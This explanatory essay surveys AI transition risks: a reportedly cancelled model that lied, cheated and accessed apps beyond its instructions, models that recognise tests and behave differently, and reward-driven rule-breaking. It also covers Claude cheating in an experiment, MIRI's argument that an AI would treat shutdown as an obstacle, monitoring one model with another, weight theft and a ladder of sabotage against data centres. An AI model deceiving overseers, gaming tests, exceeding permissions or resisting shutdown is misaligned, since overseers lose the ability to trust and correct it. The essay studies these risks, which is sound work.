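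*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. People have fewer chances to check a model that works alone for longer, so they need it to be more honest than its predecessor, but this one was less honest. OpenAI presumably did not want that.

The decision is also good evidence that a company's own checks can work. OpenAI tested the model, found the problem and gave up a major product launch while Anthropic and Google were close competitors. This suggests that competition doesn't always make companies ignore safety.

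But the check worked at release, and a company can cancel a release and keep using the model itself. Jain said that OpenAI also wants development inside the company to be safe, which is the right aim, but outsiders are much less able to see whether it succeeds. A project that never intended to release its model would not have a launch date by which it had to make the decision.

The check also depended on the model doing badly in tests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that leading models can often recognise when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra among other sources. A model that was just as deceptive but better at recognising tests might have passed. They also argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward, citing reports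 by OpenAI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute on security incidents in the summer of 2026. These include a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead, partly for safety reasons. A leader with a one-year lead could use some of that time to make its AI safe and still finish first, while a leader with a one-week lead could not. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was a small example of using a lead this way.

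A lead helps only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US government would, since the Trump administration has declared that it wants to dominate AI and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They think racing brings three risks: the United States could lose, the race could set off a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. It's faster to build AI without making it safe, so a race favours developers who skip safety work. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

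*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises concerns about how much risk officials would accept in such a race. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They recall that before the first nuclear test, scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Officials who thought that losing to a rival was as bad as death might accept a 10% chance of losing control of AI, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

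The danger would be greatest if AI took over AI research completely. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. A company that ran 10,000 copies would have the equivalent of a million researchers, and people could not follow all of their work. Hendrycks and colleagues think that letting this run at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lead to loss of control. That prediction may be too pessimistic, because it assumes the safeguards would not improve much in the meantime, but a project in a hurry would have less time to improve them.

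Companies face similar pressure from one another. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies in 2025 that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. Outside testing before a release had also shrunk to days or weeks, whereas some companies had previously held a model back for many months.

Rendall and colleagues question whether the United States and China are racing. China does not publicly appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange if it believed it was in a race for world dominance. But if American officials keep talking about a race, China may decide it has to join one.

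### Theft and leaks

A developer could suddenly lose its lead if someone copied its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer might not notice.

Someone who stole a model's weights would probably use the model less carefully than its developer. They could run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and could train away its refusals. They might also know less about its flaws. OpenAI knew how deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra was, but someone who had stolen it would not necessarily have known.

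Exclusive access to a model makes its theft more harmful because others have not prepared for attacks that use it. In late May 2026, for example, open-source maintainers had yet to fix most of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A thief who had copied Mythos Preview by then could have used it to find and attack many of these flaws. Defenders would have lost the months they expected to have before similar models became widely available.

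The leading companies were poorly prepared for such a theft in 2025. Brundage cites security experts at RAND who found the companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers. Clymer and colleagues also thought adequate security would take years and require far more than the companies were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough for an attacker to spy on most AI companies. Spying on staff is easier than copying a large model, but it could help a thief find a way in.

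AI has become much better at finding software flaws since then, which helps the companies repair their own systems and helps thieves break into them. This skill does less to protect a company from its own employees. A foreign government could bribe or blackmail one who already has access.

The reported break-in to Mythos Preview through a contractor's access was less serious than a theft of the weights would have been, because the developer can close an account once it discovers the misuse but cannot recall a stolen copy.

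A stolen model might also keep improving. Clymer and colleagues worry about AI that could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, helped by only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. A thief with such a model could build more powerful systems without hiring a team of researchers, or the AI might copy itself out of the company and keep improving on its own. But the paper's definition of such AI allows for up to 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and hardly any thief has that much. Brundage also expects computing power to be the main limit on what a state could do with a stolen model. A large government is therefore the most worrying thief for now, though a small group could still do a lot of damage without improving the model.

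Theft can sometimes benefit everyone else. If a company were planning to seize power, a leak could give its opponents the means to resist, and Clymer and colleagues accept that wider access can reduce the concentration of power. A secret theft by one government would help the public much less, because only two actors would hold the system instead of one, and the first might still believe it was far ahead.

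The obvious way for a company to protect its model from foreign spies is to give fewer people access to it. But this also leaves fewer people to notice if the model is misaligned or an executive is misusing it.

### How mutual sabotage is supposed to prevent war

A government that expects a rival to become permanently stronger has a reason to attack while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of such an attack could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

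According to one argument, a country that gets close to superintelligence could dominate every other country if it keeps control of the AI, or endanger everyone if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, whichever outcome they expect.

They also have the means. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions that a rival could take:

| Level | Examples |
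|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing the model, secretly damaging training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

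A country seeking dominance through AI would find it hard to protect its data centres from rivals. Building a huge data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Each country should therefore expect its rivals to disable any AI project aimed at dominance, and so should not start one.

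Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, but that governments need to keep it stable. They recommend that the powers make clear in advance how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities. Inspections could help governments distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and countries could agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff is meant to be temporary, and to give countries a reason to accept inspections. Their strategy combines deterrence with keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

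### Could a government tell when to strike?

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects to this plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Among other things, he doubts that either the United States or China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that cyberattacks should be enough, but Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether they would be.

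Detection seems an even bigger problem. METR worked inside Anthropic and still found much of the evidence about the company's AI research ambiguous. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. If an intelligence explosion came mainly from better software, it could also happen on existing chips, without new construction that satellites could detect.

Suppose an intelligence agency assesses 1,000 suspicious projects, of which 50 are dangerously close to a decisive breakthrough and the rest are harmless. If it judges 90% of each group correctly, it would raise the alarm for 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a fairly accurate agency could still lead its government to attack mostly harmless projects.

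There is also no clear threshold for an attack. AI improves in many small steps, and a government could always decide to wait for one more, whereas nuclear powers can agree on what counts as launching a missile. The threat of attack might even encourage a country to hurry and hide its progress if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before its rival strikes, and then prevent the strike. Mazarr fears that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoia, ready to attack at the first sign of a breakthrough.

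He also objects to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, neither side had much reason to strike first because the other could retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. This objection is strong for physical attacks, which a nuclear power might answer with a much worse attack. It is weaker for quiet sabotage, which has happened before without leading to war, as with Stuxnet.

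Quiet sabotage of a training run is hard to identify, however, because runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. A developer that found corrupted training data might not know whether the cause was a bug, a foreign government or its own misaligned AI. It could blame a rival for something its own AI had done, and so overlook the misalignment. The sabotage could also damage the model's safety training and help cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent.

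Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that governments would go to war. Many leaders still think of superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would give the United States and China more reason to fight over an island they already disagree about.

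### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

The fear of permanent subordination may be exaggerated. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that even a weak country can destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country with superintelligence and a much larger economy would face the same danger if it invaded a nuclear-armed country.

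Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker, and a country fighting for its survival would accept a very high risk.

To escape this, a country would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. If the enemy had 200 weapons and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To raise that to 90%, the attacker would need to be about 99.95% reliable against each weapon, and it could never test the whole operation beforehand. The enemy could also add decoys, keep submarines moving and disconnect its command systems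 from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop somebody from smuggling in a bomb.

This argument is persuasive about deliberate conquest, but several dangers remain. Fearon accepts that new AI abilities could drive arms races and make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis. Some of the countermeasures are themselves frightening, such as hiding nuclear weapons inside a rival's territory. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons, so his argument applies to them only if a nuclear-armed ally is willing to defend them.

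Fearon takes no position on AI systems that act on their own, and he is reluctant to speculate about what superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities and people to lose, so they may not deter a misaligned AI that cares about neither.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a government might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were impossible. Fearon's argument could therefore help prevent war if enough officials in Washington and Beijing accepted it.

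### Would a faster transition be safer?

Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when countries cannot tell what their rivals have or what they plan to do with it. She draws on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma. When one country arms to protect itself, its rivals cannot be sure that it doesn't plan to attack, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. Between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other's intentions, they faced crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

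A faster transition would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI to help, since it could simulate how a blockade or a new sanction might lead to war and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. If rival governments used similar simulations, they might be less likely to misread each other.

She treats uncertainty as a state risk, one that grows with time. Brundage thinks unrestrained competition is already leading to disaster, and is more concerned about the steps people take in a hurry. Both could be right. If so, hurrying would reduce the danger of misunderstanding but increase the danger of losing control.

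Kreps also assumes moderate openness, enough for governments and leading companies to see roughly how capable each other's systems are. This assumption is the weakest part of her case while a few actors hold the strongest models. Their best systems may be secret, and the more they hurry to beat a rival, the less they will want to share. Without that openness, a faster transition would bring bigger surprises and leave less time to clear up misunderstandings. She also expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so a reader who expects it much sooner has less reason to favor speeding it up.

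### Restraint instead of threats

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The two countries would also work together against shared dangers such as terrorists with biological weapons. Each would gather better intelligence, keep up in AI and make its society harder to damage. Mazarr considers this last step the most important, and it includes stronger computer security, disaster planning and protecting AI infrastructure so that attacking it would achieve little.

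He accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other so little. His plan also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. The events of 2026 partly support this assumption. Mythos Preview was a sudden jump in one field, but it did not let the United States dominate China, and a Chinese company released a comparable model within months. His plan would be much harder to carry out if an intelligence explosion happened inside a secret project.

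Hiding AI infrastructure from a rival can also make the rival harder to reassure. Mazarr suggests concealing and dispersing this infrastructure so that a surprise attack can't destroy it. This would make it harder for China to check what the United States was building, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that even rumours of fortified data centres could cause alarm. Mazarr is probably right that a country that can survive an attack is less likely to panic, but backups and repairs would be a better way to survive one than secret sites.

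Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share what they learn about making AI safe, a form of cooperation that needs less trust. Each country has a reason to share because none benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. A company could likewise publish a better test for deception without publishing the model it used to develop the test. But some safety methods would probably also help rivals build more capable AI.

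## Which transition risks do analysts put first, and why do they disagree?

Most people who study the transition accept that AI could escape control, that its owners could use it to seize power, and that terrorists could misuse it. They disagree about which danger deserves the most attention. The disagreement matters because a measure against one danger can make another worse. For example, secrecy keeps a dangerous model away from terrorists but also helps an executive who is planning a coup.

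*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first country or company with superintelligence to control it and overpower everyone else. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect similarly fast progress, but think the builder would lose control of the AI. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of people's work without giving anybody an overwhelming military advantage or ending civilisation. Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve and whether anybody can control it, although many experts hedge between the doctrines.

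### MIRI's case for putting misaligned AI first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues at MIRI rank misaligned AI far above every other danger. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone.

The argument starts from the claim that AI will not stop at human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one to the best players. MIRI's lower bound for a superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, so each would do about 200 years of thinking a week. Experiments would slow it down, but it could need fewer of them by planning them carefully.

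Such an AI would also pursue its goals persistently, because long and difficult projects rarely succeed otherwise. The chess program Stockfish works around obstacles to winning without hating its opponent. An AI with a goal in the real world would treat attempts to shut it down or change its goal as obstacles too.

MIRI expects advanced AI to have the wrong goal. Developers adjust a model until it behaves well in training rather than writing its aims into it directly, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which helped them eat well until they invented junk food. Tests would not reliably reveal a wrong goal, because an AI that has one but cannot yet take over has good reason to behave well. Developers might get only one chance to get the goal right in an AI that can take over.

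Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer rivals. People use resources, and they could build a second superintelligence with a different goal. An AI that did not care about people would therefore have reasons to get rid of them.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They think it hardly matters whether a democracy, a dictatorship or a company builds superintelligence, because none of them would control it. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. As a first step, governments would track the necessary hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut that work down.

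In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei objects that this treats a vague argument about incentives as proof. The argument assumes that an AI has one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. In one experiment, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where it could. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had taken on the character of a bad person. They solved this by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments.

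Hardly anyone would have predicted that from theory, so it counts against MIRI's confidence, and also against anyone's confidence that the next model will be fine. Amodei accepts a more moderate version of the worry, in which some models develop strange and destructive aims for reasons nobody foresaw.

Another objection is about how quickly AI surpasses people. *The Problem* claims that AI becomes vastly better than people at a skill as soon as it has the skill at all, or very soon afterwards. In the comments on its LessWrong version, one reader proposes a weaker claim, that people usually stop being able to compete within a handful of years. Another replies that this substantially complicates the argument for expecting a takeover. The second reader seems right, because a few years with AI of roughly human ability would give people time to use it for safety research.

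MIRI's argument is strongest on testing. Anthropic's researchers altered one model's internal workings so that it would behave as if nobody were testing it, and it became more misaligned. This is good evidence that tests miss some misalignment, but not that the model secretly aims to take over. An estimate of 90% also requires great confidence in all four steps of the argument, each of which would have to be about 97% likely if they were independent. MIRI could reply that they are not independent, since the abilities that make an AI useful also make it dangerous. The estimate still seems too high, given how often AI's behaviour has surprised people.

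### The case for putting human rulers first

Researchers at Forethought, including Davidson and Hadshar, treat a seizure of power by people as a danger comparable to a takeover by AI. 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover as its top problem but also lists extreme power concentration among the most pressing.

The best argument for this position is that fewer unexpected things have to happen. The AI only has to do what its owners ask, and history has many examples of people who wanted unchecked power and used it terribly. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

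A small group could also gain control without a coup. 80,000 Hours imagines a company, Apex AI, that gains three of the nine seats on a government council that controls all American AI development, and also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States, and the president drops the proposal. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear that it is in the national interest. After a few years of this, Apex's executives could take over openly, but they don't need to.

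In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and one public grant programme, worth $4 million, so extra work might achieve a lot. Most powerful people are also potential allies, because they would lose out if somebody else took control of everything.

Critics can reply that concentration would reduce other dangers, because a developer without rivals would have less reason to rush and fewer people would be able to build biological weapons. 80,000 Hours accepts this but points out that the struggle to become the sole power could be very dangerous. It also worries that publicity could backfire, since people who think everyone else is trying to seize power may try to do so first. Perhaps the most important doubt is whether any company or country will get far enough ahead to overwhelm existing institutions.

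### Misuse after AI spreads

Misuse influenced access to AI in 2026 more than any other danger did. It was Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos Preview, and the June export controls responded to a reported jailbreak. Companies and governments acted as if misuse came first, whatever they thought about the longer term.

Amodei makes a good argument for worrying that individuals could use AI to cause mass death. Killing on that scale requires both motive and ability, and few people have both. Someone who could make a dangerous virus probably has a doctorate, a good career and a lot to lose. AI could give the same ability to a disturbed person who would never have completed the years of study it otherwise requires.

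Suppose that one in a million of the world's six billion adults would release a deadly virus if they could, and that one in 100,000 has the skill. If motive and skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.06. If AI gave everyone the skill, that number would rise to 6,000. Safeguards that stopped 99.9% of them would still leave six. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Amodei thinks somebody would eventually succeed.

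However, the calculation leaves out the physical work of getting materials, making the weapon and spreading it without being caught. Governments can also make an attack harder or less deadly by screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and preparing vaccines.

Even Amodei does not put misuse by individuals first, and he is probably substantially more worried about governments and other established actors using AI to seize power. This seems reasonable, because society could recover from most attacks, even ones that killed millions, but a dictatorship might be permanent.

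### Barak's worry about restricting AI to a few

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, considers several ways the transition could go badly. He guesses that no single one would be responsible. He calls the most likely bad outcome a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems add up to a disaster, much as several governments stumbled into the First World War without wanting four years of fighting.

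In his example, people blame AI for large job losses, and the backlash slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack. The government panics and stops the general release of new models, so that only AI companies and security agencies have the best ones. Rumours spread about what these systems can do, and China begins a secret project of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage, and attacks.

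The restriction in this story is a safety measure, but it helps cause the war. Barak wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks, and he is particularly concerned about restrictions that reserve advanced AI for a few people. He argues that if a model is reliable enough for national security work or for training its successor, its developer should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. Secret uses are riskier because fewer people would notice a failure.

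That is a good argument if the danger comes from the model itself, but a weaker one if it comes from the users. Anthropic could trust its partners to repair software with Mythos Preview without trusting everyone to do the same. Barak accepts that a model with a billion users faces different attacks, but thinks monitoring would deter many of them. A North Korean intelligence officer might risk having the model refuse a request, but not having monitoring reveal the whole plan.

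He is less worried than MIRI about AI takeover because he thinks current models show only "bounded misalignment". A model might cheat on a task or break an obvious rule to finish it, but it does not pretend to do the task while working on something unrelated. If this is right, a company can use one model to monitor another, since the two will not share a secret plan, and adding more monitors raises the chance of catching a failure.

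Events since July have tested Barak's argument only a little. OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions, which fits his description, but it was also deceptive, which would make it a less trustworthy monitor. A secret loyalty would be a more serious problem for his argument. If an executive had built the same loyalty into both the monitor and the model it monitors, they would share a hidden aim even if neither would have developed one by itself.

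Barak also models AI research as a continuous process in which misalignment either grows or shrinks, because it is unlikely to stay constant. If each generation of AI had 10% less misalignment than the last, about 35% of the original amount would remain after ten generations, whereas 10% more each time would leave 2.6 times as much. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but considers this unproven.

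He does not want to rely on AI with a good character to stop a dictator, as Anthropic partly hopes to do. Even if a model could tell that its work was part of a coup, he does not think AI should make such decisions. He would rather give courts, legislators and journalists strong AI to oversee the government. An AI monitor could read far more secret documents than a human inspector, and officials could erase its memory afterwards. This is one of his best ideas, but the officials under inspection must not choose the monitor.

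### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not expect a short, decisive period in which somebody could win control of everything. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They argue that an invention changes the world only once people use it widely, and that organisations usually take decades to reorganise around one.

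They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In *AI Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan says many of these measures would concentrate the power of companies and governments. Keeping a dangerous ability from spreading would also make the shock more sudden when it did spread. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that stopping the spread relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society.

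The events of 2026 partly support them, since slow repairs and ordinary carelessness left organisations open to attack however good the defenders' AI was.

However, an AI company can use its own AI for research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Claude's share of Anthropic's research is growing fast, which does not look like slow adoption. If an intelligence explosion happened inside one company, hospitals and government offices could still be using old software when it ended. Slow adoption elsewhere would then increase the company's advantage.

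Narayanan and Kapoor also describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the median and still think there was a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would justify a lot of preparation. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

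### Amodei and Gawdat on the dangerous passage

Amodei and Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, both describe the transition as a dangerous period that leads to something much better, but they disagree about who should be in charge at the end of it.

In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared in one country and worked ten times as fast as everyone else. The country might have hostile aims, hire itself out to terrorists, or obey a dictator. Even a peaceful country could put huge numbers of people out of work or change the world too quickly for others to adjust. In January, Amodei thought AI this capable could be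 one or two years away, or considerably further.

He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party seizing power with AI, followed in order by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. To prevent AI-enabled dictatorship, he would stop selling advanced chips to China, arm democracies with AI, and ban democratic governments from using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He thinks the odds of getting through the transition are good.

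Amodei leads a company that profits from advanced AI, and Quartz described his warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". His advice on chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic sells AI to the democratic governments he wants to arm, so those recommendations need independent support. The parts of the essay that go against his interests deserve more trust. He lists AI companies as a danger, which he admits is awkward for a chief executive, and he supports transparency laws that bind large developers and exempt smaller ones.

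Gawdat thinks the danger comes from people. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* reports his forecast that AI will magnify the harm people already do with surveillance, weapons and the pursuit of profit, causing a bad period that will begin in 2027 and last 12 to 15 years. He still expected rapid change in September 2026, when he said that AI would make the world unrecognisable by the end of 2027 (Vlachakis, 2026, *Mo Gawdat*).

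His reasoning starts with a prisoner's dilemma. Every company and government fears losing its position if a rival leads in AI, so they all race. In Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, he says each side must then use its AI in war and business or become irrelevant. He expects that people will eventually be unable to keep up and will leave the decisions to AI, and that this will save them. In his example, a general orders an AI army to kill a million people, but the AI instead reaches an agreement with the enemy's AI in a microsecond. His dates for this handover are inconsistent. He first puts it 12 to 15 years away, and later in the same interview five to seven years away, or 12 at most.

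The first half of this argument is plausible, but the second depends on his belief that greater intelligence leads to kindness because it avoids waste, including the waste of lives. What counts as waste depends on the goal. An AI whose goal was to cover the Earth with computers might treat farms as a waste of land. His scenario also requires at least two powerful AI systems that are free to disobey. If one ruler had exclusive access to a loyal AI, that AI would have no equal to negotiate with and no reason to refuse orders.

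### How the dangers compare

Only 80,000 Hours discusses most of the points in this table directly, so several of the other entries are inferences.

| Danger put first | Probability | Severity | Reversibility | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI (MIRI) | Above 90% without strong government action | Extinction | None | Companies make little serious effort | No technical solution soon, but a worldwide halt could work |
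| Human power concentration (80,000 Hours) | High enough to be very concerning | Most people lose any political say | Probably very low | A few dozen people work on it | Unclear, with some promising measures |
| Misuse for destruction (Amodei's argument) | Likely eventually if safeguards fail | Possibly millions of deaths | Society could probably recover | Some companies lack safeguards | Fairly good for software, worse for biology |
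| Many smaller failures (Barak) | The likeliest of the bad outcomes | Up to a major war | Depends on the outcome | Hard to say for such a broad danger | Safety research and better oversight help |
| Harms of a normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | No figure | Serious, but short of takeover | Fairly high | Governments invest too little in resilience | Good if governments act |

The rows are hard to compare because the analysts have different levels of AI in mind. MIRI's row is about superintelligence, while terrorists or a would-be dictator could cause great harm with much weaker AI. Someone could, without contradiction, worry most about misuse this year, coups once armies depend on AI, and extinction after that.

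### Why the rankings differ

Narayanan and Kapoor differ from nearly all the other analysts here in expecting AI to take decades to change the world. On that timeline, ordinary policy may be enough, because courts, voters and competitors have time to respond. They may not have time if one company can make years of progress in a few months.

Whether people fear AI systems or their owners more depends largely on how hard they think alignment is. Suppose that a small group would seize power in 20% of the futures in which AI is controllable, slightly below the 23% estimate in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, and that AI would take over in 50% of the futures in which it isn't. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will be controllable would then put the chance of human takeover at 18% and AI takeover at 5%. Someone who thinks that chance is 10% would put them at 2% and 45%. The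 two risks are equal when the chance of controllable AI is about 71%. These inputs are guesses, but the example shows how two people can agree about human nature and politics and still rank the dangers in opposite orders.

People's views on misuse depend mostly on whether they think AI helps attackers or defenders more. Barak and Amodei disagree about this less than one might expect. In computer security, Barak thinks AI will end up helping defenders more, and Amodei has at least some hope that they can keep up. Amodei is much more pessimistic about biology, where he expects any response to an attack to come too late, while Barak is unsure. Barak also suggests that defenders could win in many fields if good actors had far more computing power than bad ones. That would help against terrorists, but not if the bad actor were the government or company with the most computing power.

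Finally, analysts disagree about whom to trust. MIRI distrusts every developer, but its proposed halt would require governments to track hardware and control AI research worldwide. Narayanan fears that such powers would themselves do harm. Amodei trusts democracies more than autocracies, within limits, whereas Barak wants the public and the press to have strong AI so that they can rely less on trust. 80,000 Hours points out that all of them face a difficulty, because closer government supervision of companies might prevent a coup by executives but make one by officials easier.

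More evidence could settle some of these disagreements. If researchers repeatedly caught models secretly working towards unrelated long-term aims, Barak should move towards MIRI's view. If automated research sped up sharply inside one company, Narayanan and Kapoor should worry more about a decisive lead. Evidence about whether a leader can be trusted is harder to get in advance, because a leader who plans to abuse power has a strong incentive to look trustworthy.

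### Are AI takeover and human takeover different dangers?

A modern coup might rely on AI for planning, propaganda and force, so it may not be obvious whether a person or the AI has taken over. One test is whether the ruler could stop the AI or change its aims if the two disagreed. If not, the AI is in charge, even if the ruler still holds the title of president.

It might be impossible to apply this test at the time, because an obedient AI and a misaligned one waiting for a better opportunity would both help with the coup. Even the ruler might not know which kind he had, and he would probably avoid a disagreement that could reveal the answer. In an intermediate case, a ruler might keep the power to give orders but get all his information from an AI with different goals, which would therefore determine the options he considered.

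A human power grab that uses AI is easier to distinguish from an AI takeover beforehand than while it is happening. People build secret loyalties into an AI deliberately, while misaligned aims come from training that went wrong, so the two problems call for partly different remedies. Better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also gives a would-be dictator AI systems that follow orders more reliably. 80,000 Hours notes that fear of misalignment might deter some people from attempting a coup, since the AI could turn on them.

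Other remedies work against both dangers. Good audits can find hidden aims wherever they came from, and strong security makes it harder for either people or AI systems to tamper with training. Analysts can therefore reasonably estimate the two dangers separately, as long as they don't assume that the dangers are independent or that money spent on one never helps with the other.

### What surveys and forecasts can't settle

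EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* reports that roughly 40% of surveyed AI researchers saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress. It also reports that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a figure from Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025. Only about a fifth of those experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power and resources, which is one of MIRI's main arguments for the danger.

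The most widely cited survey of this kind dates from late 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The worry is common among people who know the field, but their answers are unstable, differing by as much as 13 percentage points between questions.

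Forecasts by individuals vary even more. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as suggesting a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, gave a range of 10% to 90% in 2023. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99%. Averaging these figures would make little sense, because some cover a fixed period and others do not, and MIRI's 90% applies only if governments fail to act.

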